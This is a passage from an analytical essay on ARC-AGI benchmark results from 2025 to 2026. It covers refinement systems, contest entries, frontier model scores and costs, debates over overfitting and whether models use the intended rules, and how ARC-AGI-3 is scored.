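
Refinement mainly helps on puzzles that the model can already solve on some attempts. Grok 4 solved about 16% of the tasks without help, and Berman's system, which made up to 40 attempts at each, scored 29.4%. If every attempt had an independent 16% chance of success and the system always recognised a right answer, its chance of solving a task within n attempts would be 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which is 58% for five attempts and 99.9% for 40. Errors in checking explain some of the shortfall, but Grok 4 must have got most of the remaining puzzles wrong almost every time.

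Berman collected more than 100,000 records of models asserting obvious falsehoods. A model might think for 20 minutes, declare a lopsided shape symmetrical, and fail to recognize the error even after a correction. He called these gaps "dead reasoning zones" and concluded that models learn reasoning separately for each subject instead of learning general logic. His view is close to that of the skeptics, but he thought models were improving fast and expected further training to fix the problem.

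Land's results raise doubts about how much of the gain comes from refinement. His system generates up to 29 answers independently. Some of the models read the puzzle as text, some read it as a picture, and some write a program to solve it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the answers, with the reasoning behind them, and choose two. Land also tried giving the model a hint from an earlier pass, but found that this made its answers more alike. He admitted that he had not compared the two approaches with equal budgets, so this evidence is informal. Still, his 72.9% run involved almost no refinement in the usual sense, because the privacy mode prevented the models from testing and correcting their programs.

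His data from the public set show that most of the performance came from asking strong models many times in different ways. The set's 120 tasks contain 167 test grids, and for 144 of those grids at least one candidate answer was right. A simple vote among the candidates would have solved 120 grids, or 72%. The judges' choices solved seven more, and in one other case the judges assembled a correct answer from pieces of several wrong ones, bringing the total to 128.

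For one of the seven extra grids, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one candidate was right. The judges found that the candidates disagreed only about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used their two attempts to cover both possibilities. The judges did worse on a task where the examples show water flowing downward and the test adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges rejected the few that accounted for them.

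### The Kaggle contest

ARC Prize runs its own competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, under much tighter limits. Entrants can't use commercial models over the internet. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. At Poetiq's price, $50 would have covered fewer than two tasks.

In 2025 the contest ran from March to early November and drew 1,455 teams. The winner, NVARC, solved 24% of the private tasks at a cost of 20 cents per task. The next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%, and no team came near the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize said it would run the ARC-AGI-2 competition again in 2026.

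NVARC relied on test-time training, in which the solver adjusts a neural network's weights for each new puzzle, using that puzzle's examples. ARC Prize also counts this as refinement, since the network takes the place of the program and improves slightly at each step. NVARC also trained its models beforehand on many artificial puzzles.

Other entrants used refinement without a language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, which builds on an earlier design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, improves its answer in up to 16 steps. It has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with billions in large language models. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and is not trained in advance. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameter values and trains for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It scored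 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

These results support Chollet's belief that there are better ideas than making language models larger, but they also make it harder to treat an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. A network that can only solve grid puzzles scored 8% on a test where GPT-4.5, which can converse and write software, had scored zero. If a specialised network can outscore a broadly capable model, the test measures something narrower than general ability, and a low score is weaker evidence that a language model lacks that ability.

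In *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (2025), ARC Prize concluded that closing the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 was now mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap still required new science. Six months earlier it had called the results on the same test a complete failure. The contest results fit the efficiency claim well, since the best entry that could run cheaply and without a commercial model was still more than 60 points short of the score needed for the prize.

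### The model's share and the designer's

Press coverage tended to credit the people who wrote the software. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* described Poetiq's result as coming from a smarter way of orchestrating existing models, not from a new model. That description fits the 23 points Poetiq added, but the other 31 came from the underlying model, which was only days old.

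Berman's experience points more towards the models as the source of the gains. In an interview with the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, he said that his evolutionary framework had stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and that stronger models had let him replace Python with English. The system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and 79.6% with Grok 4.

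People who credit the models can therefore reply to the skeptics that the same loops achieved much less when the models were weaker. The final scores support this, but the gains over the models' own scores don't. Before Berman's first entry, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had combined GPT-4o with a Python interpreter and reached 43% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o alone scored 5%. That gain was larger than any in late 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, Berman's loop added about 13 points to Grok 4, and Poetiq's added 23 to Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's gain may have been larger because its model was better, but the loops were also different, and neither Berman nor Poetiq published results on that test for their loop with a weak model.

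New models also caught up with the loops quickly. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting came out within weeks of Poetiq's announcement and scored 52.9% on its own, at a sixteenth of the cost. New models overtook some loops even sooner. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), said that Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think scored far above Pang's and Berman's systems. This is fair for Deep Think at 45%, but Gemini 3 Pro led Berman by less than two points. Loops built around GPT-5.2 later regained the lead.

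The designers contributed knowledge of ARC. Land tested nine ways of writing out the grids and found that a poor choice reduced performance by about 10%. In the prompt for his judges, he warns that the test often introduces new mechanics, which a person seeing an ARC puzzle for the first time wouldn't know. ARC Prize described the refinement software it had seen in 2025 as domain-specific. But Land found that more detailed instructions, including hints to look for symmetry or rotation, made the models worse on the hardest tasks, and his final prompt contains little beyond a statement of the problem. His system also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which he had not used in developing it.

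None of these designers told the model the rule of any hidden puzzle. The software could only show that a proposed rule was wrong, and the model had to think of a better one. Refinement scores are therefore evidence against the broad claim that language models can't adapt to anything new, as long as the puzzles were new to the models. ARC Prize had some doubt about that because, when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the digits by the correct ARC colours, though nobody had mentioned ARC or colours to it. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training, but could not tell how much this had helped.

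### The neurosymbolic reading

Some critics of scaling had long recommended something like these systems. In October 2024, ARC Prize published a post called *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. Pang's system does what the title describes, using a neural network to write programs and an interpreter to run them.

Marcus has argued for thirty years for what he calls neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols such as program code, logical rules and databases. In July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he claimed that the leading companies had quietly adopted it. His main evidence was a graph from the Grok 4 launch of results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. More computation brought diminishing returns, while access to tools such as Python brought a large jump. The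 essay doesn't discuss ARC and came two months before Berman's ARC-AGI-2 result, so applying it to refinement systems extends his argument.

Marcus quoted Chollet's remark that a language model combined with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and he also counted searching through several solutions and combining the results as symbolic techniques. By that definition, every system in this section that uses a language model is neurosymbolic. Marcus thought a neurosymbolic design was probably necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and he doubted that attaching an interpreter to a language model was the right design. In a later post on X, he denied that he regarded the companies' use of such tools as a failure.

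The ARC results fit poorly with a narrow version of his argument, in which running exact code made the difference. If it had, scores should have fallen without it. But when Berman replaced Python with English, he got the best ARC-AGI-2 score anyone had reached, and Land's system scored 72.9% when the models couldn't test their code. Programs were useful in Land's system, but hardly more so than pictures. Of the 130 public test grids for which it had produced all 29 candidates, seven were solved only by programs, six only from pictures and two only from text.

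The only symbolic part left in Berman's and Land's systems is the outer program, which keeps the scores, decides what to retry and picks the final answers. It is legitimate to call such systems neurosymbolic, but by that standard nearly any software that calls a model twice and compares the results qualifies, and it becomes hard to say what result would have counted against Marcus. Participants in an earlier forum discussion of Greenblatt's work, *LLM + interpreter is considered neurosymbolic rather than just ‘scale.’*, had the same argument. One replied that human programmers are also much worse without a Python interpreter, and nobody concludes from this that evolution failed to produce intelligent programmers.

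Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for "the bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He thinks this approach is probably a mistake. Scientific American quotes him as saying that the lesson still applies and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is likely to be an error. He would have predicted how quickly GPT-5.2 matched Poetiq's result.

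GPT-5.2's result does not refute Marcus, because OpenAI has not said how the model works, and a reasoning model may carry out its own refinement as it writes. ARC Prize interprets long chains of reasoning as programs in ordinary language that the model checks and corrects. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize also expected refinement methods to move into the companies' own products. If they did, the models learned through training to do what Poetiq's programmers had written by hand, which fits Sutton's view better than Marcus's. Marcus's case against scaling is strongest for base models such as GPT-4.5, its original target.

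## Frontier models pass 80% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Refinement systems led ARC-AGI-2 only briefly. On 12 February 2026, nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's 72.9%, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% without any outside software. The best models had scored about 3% in May 2025, so anyone who had cited those early failures had to explain a rise of about eighty points in nine months. A skeptic could discount the rise by arguing that the scores cost too much, that companies had trained for the test, or that models reached the right answers by the wrong method.

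### The scores

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high setting | June 2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Grok 4 | Summer 2025 | about 16% | $2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
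| Gemini 3 Deep Think, later version | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 77.1% | $0.96 |

The scores for Deep Think, GPT-5.2 Pro and the two Claude models are for the semi-private tasks and come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, as reported in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the ARC tests by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026). The Gemini 3.1 Pro score comes from *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The costs are less certain than the scores. ARC Prize labels some of them provisional because it estimated them from Gemini 3 Pro's prices before the model in question went on sale, and the Deep Think costs are probably among these.

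Two later scores are higher still. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, from 9 July 2026, is 92.5%, and OpenAI, which makes both models, reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. It is safest to treat the Sol score as the company's own figure too. The two scores differ by only three puzzles out of 120, so ARC-AGI-2 had come close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems.

A score of 84.6% is enough to show that models had overtaken the average person, without either of those figures. Allowing for chance in the choice of 120 tasks, that score is compatible with a true success rate of about 77% to 90%, and the highest of the human averages is 75%.

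### What a dollar bought

Higher spending per task does not explain the rise in scores. In June 2025, o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83 a task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% at $0.81 in November, and its successor scored 77.1% at $0.96 in early 2026.

Vahdati and colleagues fitted a curve to the ten ARC-AGI-1 systems with published costs and found that each tenfold increase in spending went with about 15 more points. On that curve, the extra 15 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro would explain about one of the 46 points it gained. The estimate is rough because the curve comes from the older test and combines very different systems. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the two Gemini models used about the same number of tokens on a separate set of tests, which again suggests that the gain came from a better model rather than longer reasoning.

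The survey is more skeptical about the best-known fall in price. On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview scored 87.5% at about $4,500 a task, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64, a 390-fold reduction. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this to running fewer attempts in parallel. They are probably right about that pair, because the o3 preview cost only $26 a task with six samples, and GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much, though it also scored 15 points higher than the six-sample setting. But Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, scored 84.7% at 17 cents, about a 150th of the six-sample price, so there was also a large fall in price that did not come from dropping the preview's thousand attempts.

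Whether models are now cheaper than people depends on how you estimate the cost of a person's work. ARC Prize's figure for its human panel is $17 a task, and the later version of Deep Think cost less than that. Vahdati and colleagues instead count one or two minutes of work at a median wage, which comes to 30 to 60 cents. By their estimate, Deep Think costs 23 to 45 times as much as a person, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about two or three times as much.

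They also claim that AI uses six or seven orders of magnitude more energy than a brain, which they estimate uses 2,400 joules per task. That can't be right for these models. Even a million times as much energy would be about 670 kilowatt-hours per task, which would cost $67 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and Google charges less than a dollar.

The price of 96 cents per task excludes whatever a company may have spent preparing its model for puzzles of this kind, however much that was. Under Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, a learner that needs more practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent, so the cost objection becomes a question about how much the model trained on such puzzles.

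### Training for the test

In February 2026 Chollet wrote that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would go up fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark like they did for ARC-2". Targeting here means training a model on tasks made to resemble the benchmark. A Hacker News user quoted the post that September.

The quoted passage gives no evidence for its claim about ARC-AGI-2, and the claim goes further than what Chollet's own foundation, ARC Prize, said two months earlier. In its December 2025 review, the foundation said it believed models were overfitting to the first two tests but could not tell whether companies had caused this deliberately.

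ARC Prize meant a kind of overfitting that hidden test tasks don't catch. Ordinarily, an overfitted model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. But when the public and hidden tasks are very similar in kind, a reasoning model that has seen a great deal of public material can solve the hidden ones by recombining what it knows, without having seen the answers. Under Chollet's 2019 formula, practice on thousands of similar puzzles reduces how far a model must generalize to solve the test, so the same score counts for less.

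The foundation's evidence was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so this alone doesn't show that Google targeted the test. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much with finding a task's rule.

A better test of familiarity is to change the format and see how the score changes. Mitchell's group did this in an appendix to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their October 2025 study. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They then ran GPT-5.2 at its medium setting twice on the public tasks.

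| Public tasks | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Replacing the digits with punctuation lowered GPT-5.2's score by about a sixth on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. The digits are arbitrary labels, so the change should not affect a solver that relies only on understanding the puzzle. Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the usual encoding. They call the experiment preliminary, and the loss could also come from tokenization, since a language model may split strings of punctuation into tokens less neatly than strings of digits. Even if familiarity explains the whole loss, GPT-5.2 kept two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score in a format that hardly any training data can have contained. Nobody has published the same experiment on the models that scored 77% or more,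 where it would be most informative.

Other evidence limits how much targeting can explain. The leaderboard scores come from the semi-private tasks, which companies were not supposed to have, although a leak is possible. Models that were repeating answers to published puzzles should do much worse on these tasks. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems with both scores dropped an average of 10.8 points from public to semi-private tasks on ARC-AGI-1 and only 2.0 on ARC-AGI-2. Few systems have both scores, and the comparison can't detect training on puzzles of the same general kind, which would help equally on either set.

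Several companies also improved at once, which looks less like special preparation than a sudden jump by one company would. Anthropic's models went from 37.6% to 68.8% in about three months, Google's went from 31.1% to 77.1%, and OpenAI's had already passed 50% in December. But by the end of 2025, four large developers were reporting ARC scores when they released models, so all of them had a motive to prepare.

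NVARC trained on more than 100,000 artificial puzzles and scored 24% in the contest, which shows what practice alone can do. A large company with a bigger budget could go further, but a model that had only practice would need much more to reach 85%.

If Chollet is right about targeting, his remark also weakens ARC Prize's argument from spring 2025 that the low scores meant AGI needed new ideas. If companies could raise those scores to 85% by choosing training data with the test in mind, either the test did not require new ideas or the companies had found some without announcing them. Skeptics can still believe that AGI needs new ideas, but the near-zero scores no longer support that conclusion.

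### Right answers by the wrong route

Since December 2024, Mitchell had wanted to know whether models used the abstractions that the puzzles were meant to elicit. The main experiment by Beger and colleagues tests this directly. It uses ConceptARC, whose puzzles are easier than ARC's and cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids per concept.

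The researchers gave the 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both as digits and as pictures. Each model had one attempt, and had to give the output grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples through a different pattern, and those that did not fit the examples. They compared the models' results with answers and rules that people had given in an earlier study.

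In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude found the rarest colour numbers, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right. Recolouring the puzzle would break such a rule, because the colour numbers are arbitrary.

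The table gives the results for digits, with medium reasoning and access to Python. The last three columns break down only the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

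About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. The paper gives about 7% for people, but it counts rules that nobody could classify as intended ones. Excluding those, as the table does, raises the human figure to about 9%. People and models got right answers from wrong rules at similar rates, and nearly all of the difference comes from rules based on unintended patterns.

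There are good reasons to trust the general result. Four annotators independently agreed on about 85% of a sample of the rules, and the grids that models produced followed their stated rules more than 90% of the time. Individual classifications are less reliable. When the researchers ran the same puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs only a little over half the time, though the category totals stayed steady.

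The comparison with people is uneven because people saw pictures and models saw digits. A person working from digits might also notice that some numbers are bigger than others. Beger and colleagues grant this, but reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score on the digit version to humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, but it makes the finding weaker evidence about what models lack. When o3 was given images, its accuracy instead understated what it had grasped. It produced correct grids for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

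All three models also date from before the rise. None of them reached 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody has classified the rules used by the models that later passed 80%. Suppose that Deep Think relied on unintended or wrong rules as often as o3 did, and that those answers deserve no credit. Its score would fall from 84.6% to about 62%. Denying people credit for such answers would lower the average person's score from 66% to 60%. Deep Think would then be about level with the average person, which is much less impressive than a lead of almost twenty points but still far above 3%.

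*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by a team that includes two of the same researchers. They wrote a program to generate new puzzles for the 16 concepts, because the original ones had been public since 2023 and models might have trained on them. They checked 1,600 of the new puzzles by hand and gave each one ten test grids, so that a shortcut that happened to work on one grid would probably fail on another. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly downloadable models they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

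The authors read this as a failure to solve puzzles consistently, but it is less damning than it sounds. If a model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would complete ten in a row on only 1% of the puzzles, so these models must often have had a rule that worked. A person who made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete only 35%. But if a model had fully understood every rule it used, the gap between the share of grids it got right and the share of puzzles it completed would be much smaller.

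Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal patterns for different puzzles grouped together by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, even when the rules and scenes differed. The patterns did not group by the concepts the puzzles' designers had in mind. This is evidence of abstraction, though not the kind the test was built around, and it counts against the view that models only recall surface patterns.

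### The gap between the two tests

Vahdati and colleagues give a broader reason for doubt. Their main finding is that scores fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every kind of system, which they take to show a fundamental limit on combining several steps. They estimate that the average puzzle takes 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2.

Their own figures for the newest models don't fit. If the new puzzles were merely longer, and a model got each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score on the new test would be its old score raised to the power 2.7/1.3, or about 2.1.

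| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Predicted from length alone | ARC-AGI-2 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium setting, April 2025 | 53% | 27% | 2.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | 81% | 54.2% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 93.0% | 86% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 96.0% | 92% | 84.6% | 12% |

The prediction is crude, but models clearly came closer to it over time. In April 2025 o3 did about nine times worse than length alone would predict, which supports the idea that models then lacked some ability the new puzzles required. Ten months later the shortfall had shrunk to seven points. People also do worse on ARC-AGI-2, averaging 60%, compared with 64% on the older test by ARC Prize's figure or 76% by the survey's. That is a relative loss of 6% or 21%, and Deep Think's loss of 12% is between the two.

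The survey covers the field up to February 2026, but its text seems to lag behind its data. It repeats the claim of a loss across all approaches, yet it lists a 12% loss for Deep Think and later acknowledges that the loss depends on scale. It also argues that the leading models narrow the gap only by spending orders of magnitude more. However, their cost per task only about doubled between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, from $7.17 to $13.62 for Deep Think and from $1.88 to $3.64 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is larger when they are compared with the contest entries, which spend about 20 cents a task and score 24% or below. This supports the survey's view that large models do by brute coverage what a better design would do cheaply. Gemini 3.1 Pro weakens that support because it scores 77.1% at less than five times NVARC's cost, although it cost vastly more to train.

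### How the critics responded

Chollet and his foundation, ARC Prize, changed their account of what models can do. In December 2025 ARC Prize wrote that reasoning systems had shown some fluid intelligence and could adapt to tasks beyond their exact knowledge, as long as the underlying model knew the broader subject. It said companies could automate a task without new science if the model had that knowledge and could check its answers. It added that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, and that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still "within the realm of science fiction."

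This is a considerable retreat from the claim that language models can't adapt to anything new, and it may be true. But nobody has said how to measure whether a model's knowledge covers a subject before testing it there. Without such a measure, a critic can explain any success by saying the model's knowledge covered the subject, and any failure by saying it didn't.

The foundation also published fewer posts about ARC-AGI-2 once models did well on it. Between March and June 2025, when scores were near zero, ARC Prize published four posts that introduced the test or discussed results on it. The three posts it lists for 2026, up to June, are all about ARC-AGI-3. It didn't hide the new ARC-AGI-2 scores, since the leaderboard stayed up and the contest continued, but someone who read only the posts would have seen its analysis of the failures and not learned that models later did well.

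Knoop was both impressed and puzzled by Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), he noted that it had roughly doubled the previous best on ARC-AGI-2 while making obvious mistakes on dozens of the easier, older puzzles. That is an odd profile for either a model trained to beat ARC or a general reasoner. The February version of Deep Think scored 96% on the older test, so most of these mistakes did not last, at least in Google's slowest and most thorough mode.

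In 2023 Mitchell's group could base its argument on accuracy. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites 91% for people on ConceptARC and 25% for GPT-4. Two years later o3 scored 77.1% at its best setting for digits, against 73% for people on a stricter count that allowed only one attempt, and Mitchell's argument shifted to the rules behind the answers. She had raised the question of shortcuts before ARC-AGI-2 existed, though, and if the experiment had shown that o3's rules matched the human ones, she would have had little left to object to. Her argument had the most evidence of any that critics gave for discounting the scores.

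Marcus and Romero appear to have published nothing about the ARC-AGI-2 scores of early 2026. Marcus had said in 2024 that passing ARC would not be sufficient for AGI, so the higher scores don't contradict that view. They are relevant to his older claim that neural networks generalize badly beyond cases resembling their training data, which he could defend by citing the overfitting that ARC Prize described.

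Bouchard is in a harder position because he had offered ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 as an example of slow or absent progress. He was right that the best score might still be under 60% on 1 January 2026, but Deep Think passed 80% six weeks later. He had also said in advance that a high score would not be evidence of general intelligence. That caveat supports his view of AGI but not his claim about slow progress.

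## Scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over its scoring

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, six weeks after Deep Think passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2. People had solved all 135 games, but none of the four leading models ARC Prize tested reached 1%. Critics soon objected that ARC Prize had measured people and models in different ways, and within three weeks the organization had changed part of its scoring.

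### A game as a newcomer meets it

The game ls20 shows a square grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys, and nothing on the screen explains what they do or how to win. After some presses, it becomes clear that one of the objects moves and that the grid is a map. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the aim is to bring a symbol to another object, and the symbol has to go through several changes before it matches. Finishing a level opens the next one, and ls20 has seven.

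In the game vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach set heights. In cd82, the player must reproduce a small picture in the top left corner, using one key to turn a container and another to dip it in paint. Each game takes its controls from the same set of five keys, an undo key and clicks on a cell. The screen changes only after the player acts, so a model can take any amount of time before each move.

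The designers tried to keep out anything that would reward general knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game's name is four meaningless characters, so that it gives no hints. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

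ARC Prize had tested the format in the summer of 2025 with six games, three of them hidden, and a small competition. The winning entry scored 12.58% and took 255,964 actions. It used a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those more often. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to beat by persistent guessing. For the full version, it simulated up to a million random moves per game and required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, so this limit evidently didn't apply to each game's opening level, which is a deliberately easy tutorial.

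### The people who solved the games

The claim that people can solve every game rests on tests with 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game, usually of no more than 20 minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human figure of 100% follows from the selection rule, which in *ARC-AGI-3* requires at least two of about ten people to finish every level of a game.

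Ordinary players did much worse than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, lists 342 plays of the 25 public games. Players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. ARC Prize made the public games easier than the hidden ones it uses to score models, so people probably finished fewer of the hidden games.

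Two exclusions raised the human results on ARC-AGI-3 a little. ARC Prize left out people who clicked quickly through many games with little effort, and it did not count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. On ARC-AGI-2, it had counted a five-second look at a puzzle as an attempt. Both exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try.

### What the models scored

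| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4, high setting | March | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum setting | March | 0.25% |
| Grok-4.20, beta version | March | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% |

After ARC Prize revised the scoring in April, Opus 4.6's launch score rose to 0.50%, the highest of the four. The May scores use the revised method.

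ARC Prize tested the models with a minimal harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. Every model got the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest asked for the next action and told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize gave the models no other tools, although a company could run its own tools out of sight on its servers.

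### How RHAE turns actions into a score

On the earlier tests, an answer was right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 uses RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), which compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning and retries inside the model aren't counted. The idea comes from Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficient learning. An agent that quickly works out the rules will use fewer actions than one that tries everything.

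At the launch, the calculation went as follows, with S₁ standing for the score on the first level, S₂ for the second, and so on:

```
level score  =  (baseline actions / agent's actions)²,  at most 100%
game score   =  (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
total score  =  the average of all the game scores
```

An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive:

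| Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 15 | 44% |
| 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 50 | 4% |
| 10 | 100 | 1% |

ARC Prize itself uses the 10-against-100 example, but it shouldn't occur in an official run. A full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a person on any level. If that limit is based on the same human baseline as the score, an agent that finishes a level gets at least 4% for that level.

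Later levels count for more because they require players to combine what they have learned, and because luck may be enough to pass the early ones. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third, so an agent that misses only the last level can't score more than 66.7%.

In a May run, Opus 4.7 finished only the first of seven levels in the game ka59, taking 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game. The seven levels' weights add up to 28, so the first is worth at most 1/28, or 3.6%, of the game score. Opus must therefore have earned about 57% on that level, which implies a human baseline of 28 actions (the two 28s are a coincidence). On ar25, which has eight levels, it also finished only the first but scored 0.15%, which implies that it took about 4.3 times as many actions as the human baseline.

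The total score doesn't show these differences. If every semi-private game had six levels, GPT-5.5's 0.43% could mean that it finished the first level of five of the 55 games at a human pace and no other levels, or that it finished the first level of all 55 games using 3.3 times as many actions as a person. Opus 4.7 scored 0.32 points below the older Opus 4.6, which under the same assumption is less than the value of four first levels finished at a human pace.

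### How the models failed

The games record every move, so researchers can look for causes of failure that such a low score doesn't show. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three patterns of failure found in 160 recordings of the two models. The foundation wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had the programming assistants Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

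The most common failure was that a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what this meant for the game. When Opus 4.7 played cd82, it saw by its fourth move that a key turned the container and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the picture in the corner, and scored zero. In another game, cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape, then spent its moves on trying to overlap whole shapes and on a progress bar that didn't exist.

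Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as though it were Breakout, and the two models explained other games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. They then chose moves based on the analogy. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, had given the same explanation for the low scores shortly after the launch. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview in the games newsletter Push to Talk, he said that a model would think it was playing something like Battleships and could not steer itself away from that idea.

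Models sometimes won a level without working out its rules. In ka59, Opus wrongly treated a click as teleporting its character, but the mistake did not stop it from winning the first level. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking on the targets. In ar25, Opus identified the mirrored movement at once but found the second level's new rule only at move 227, and then invented further rules about punching holes.

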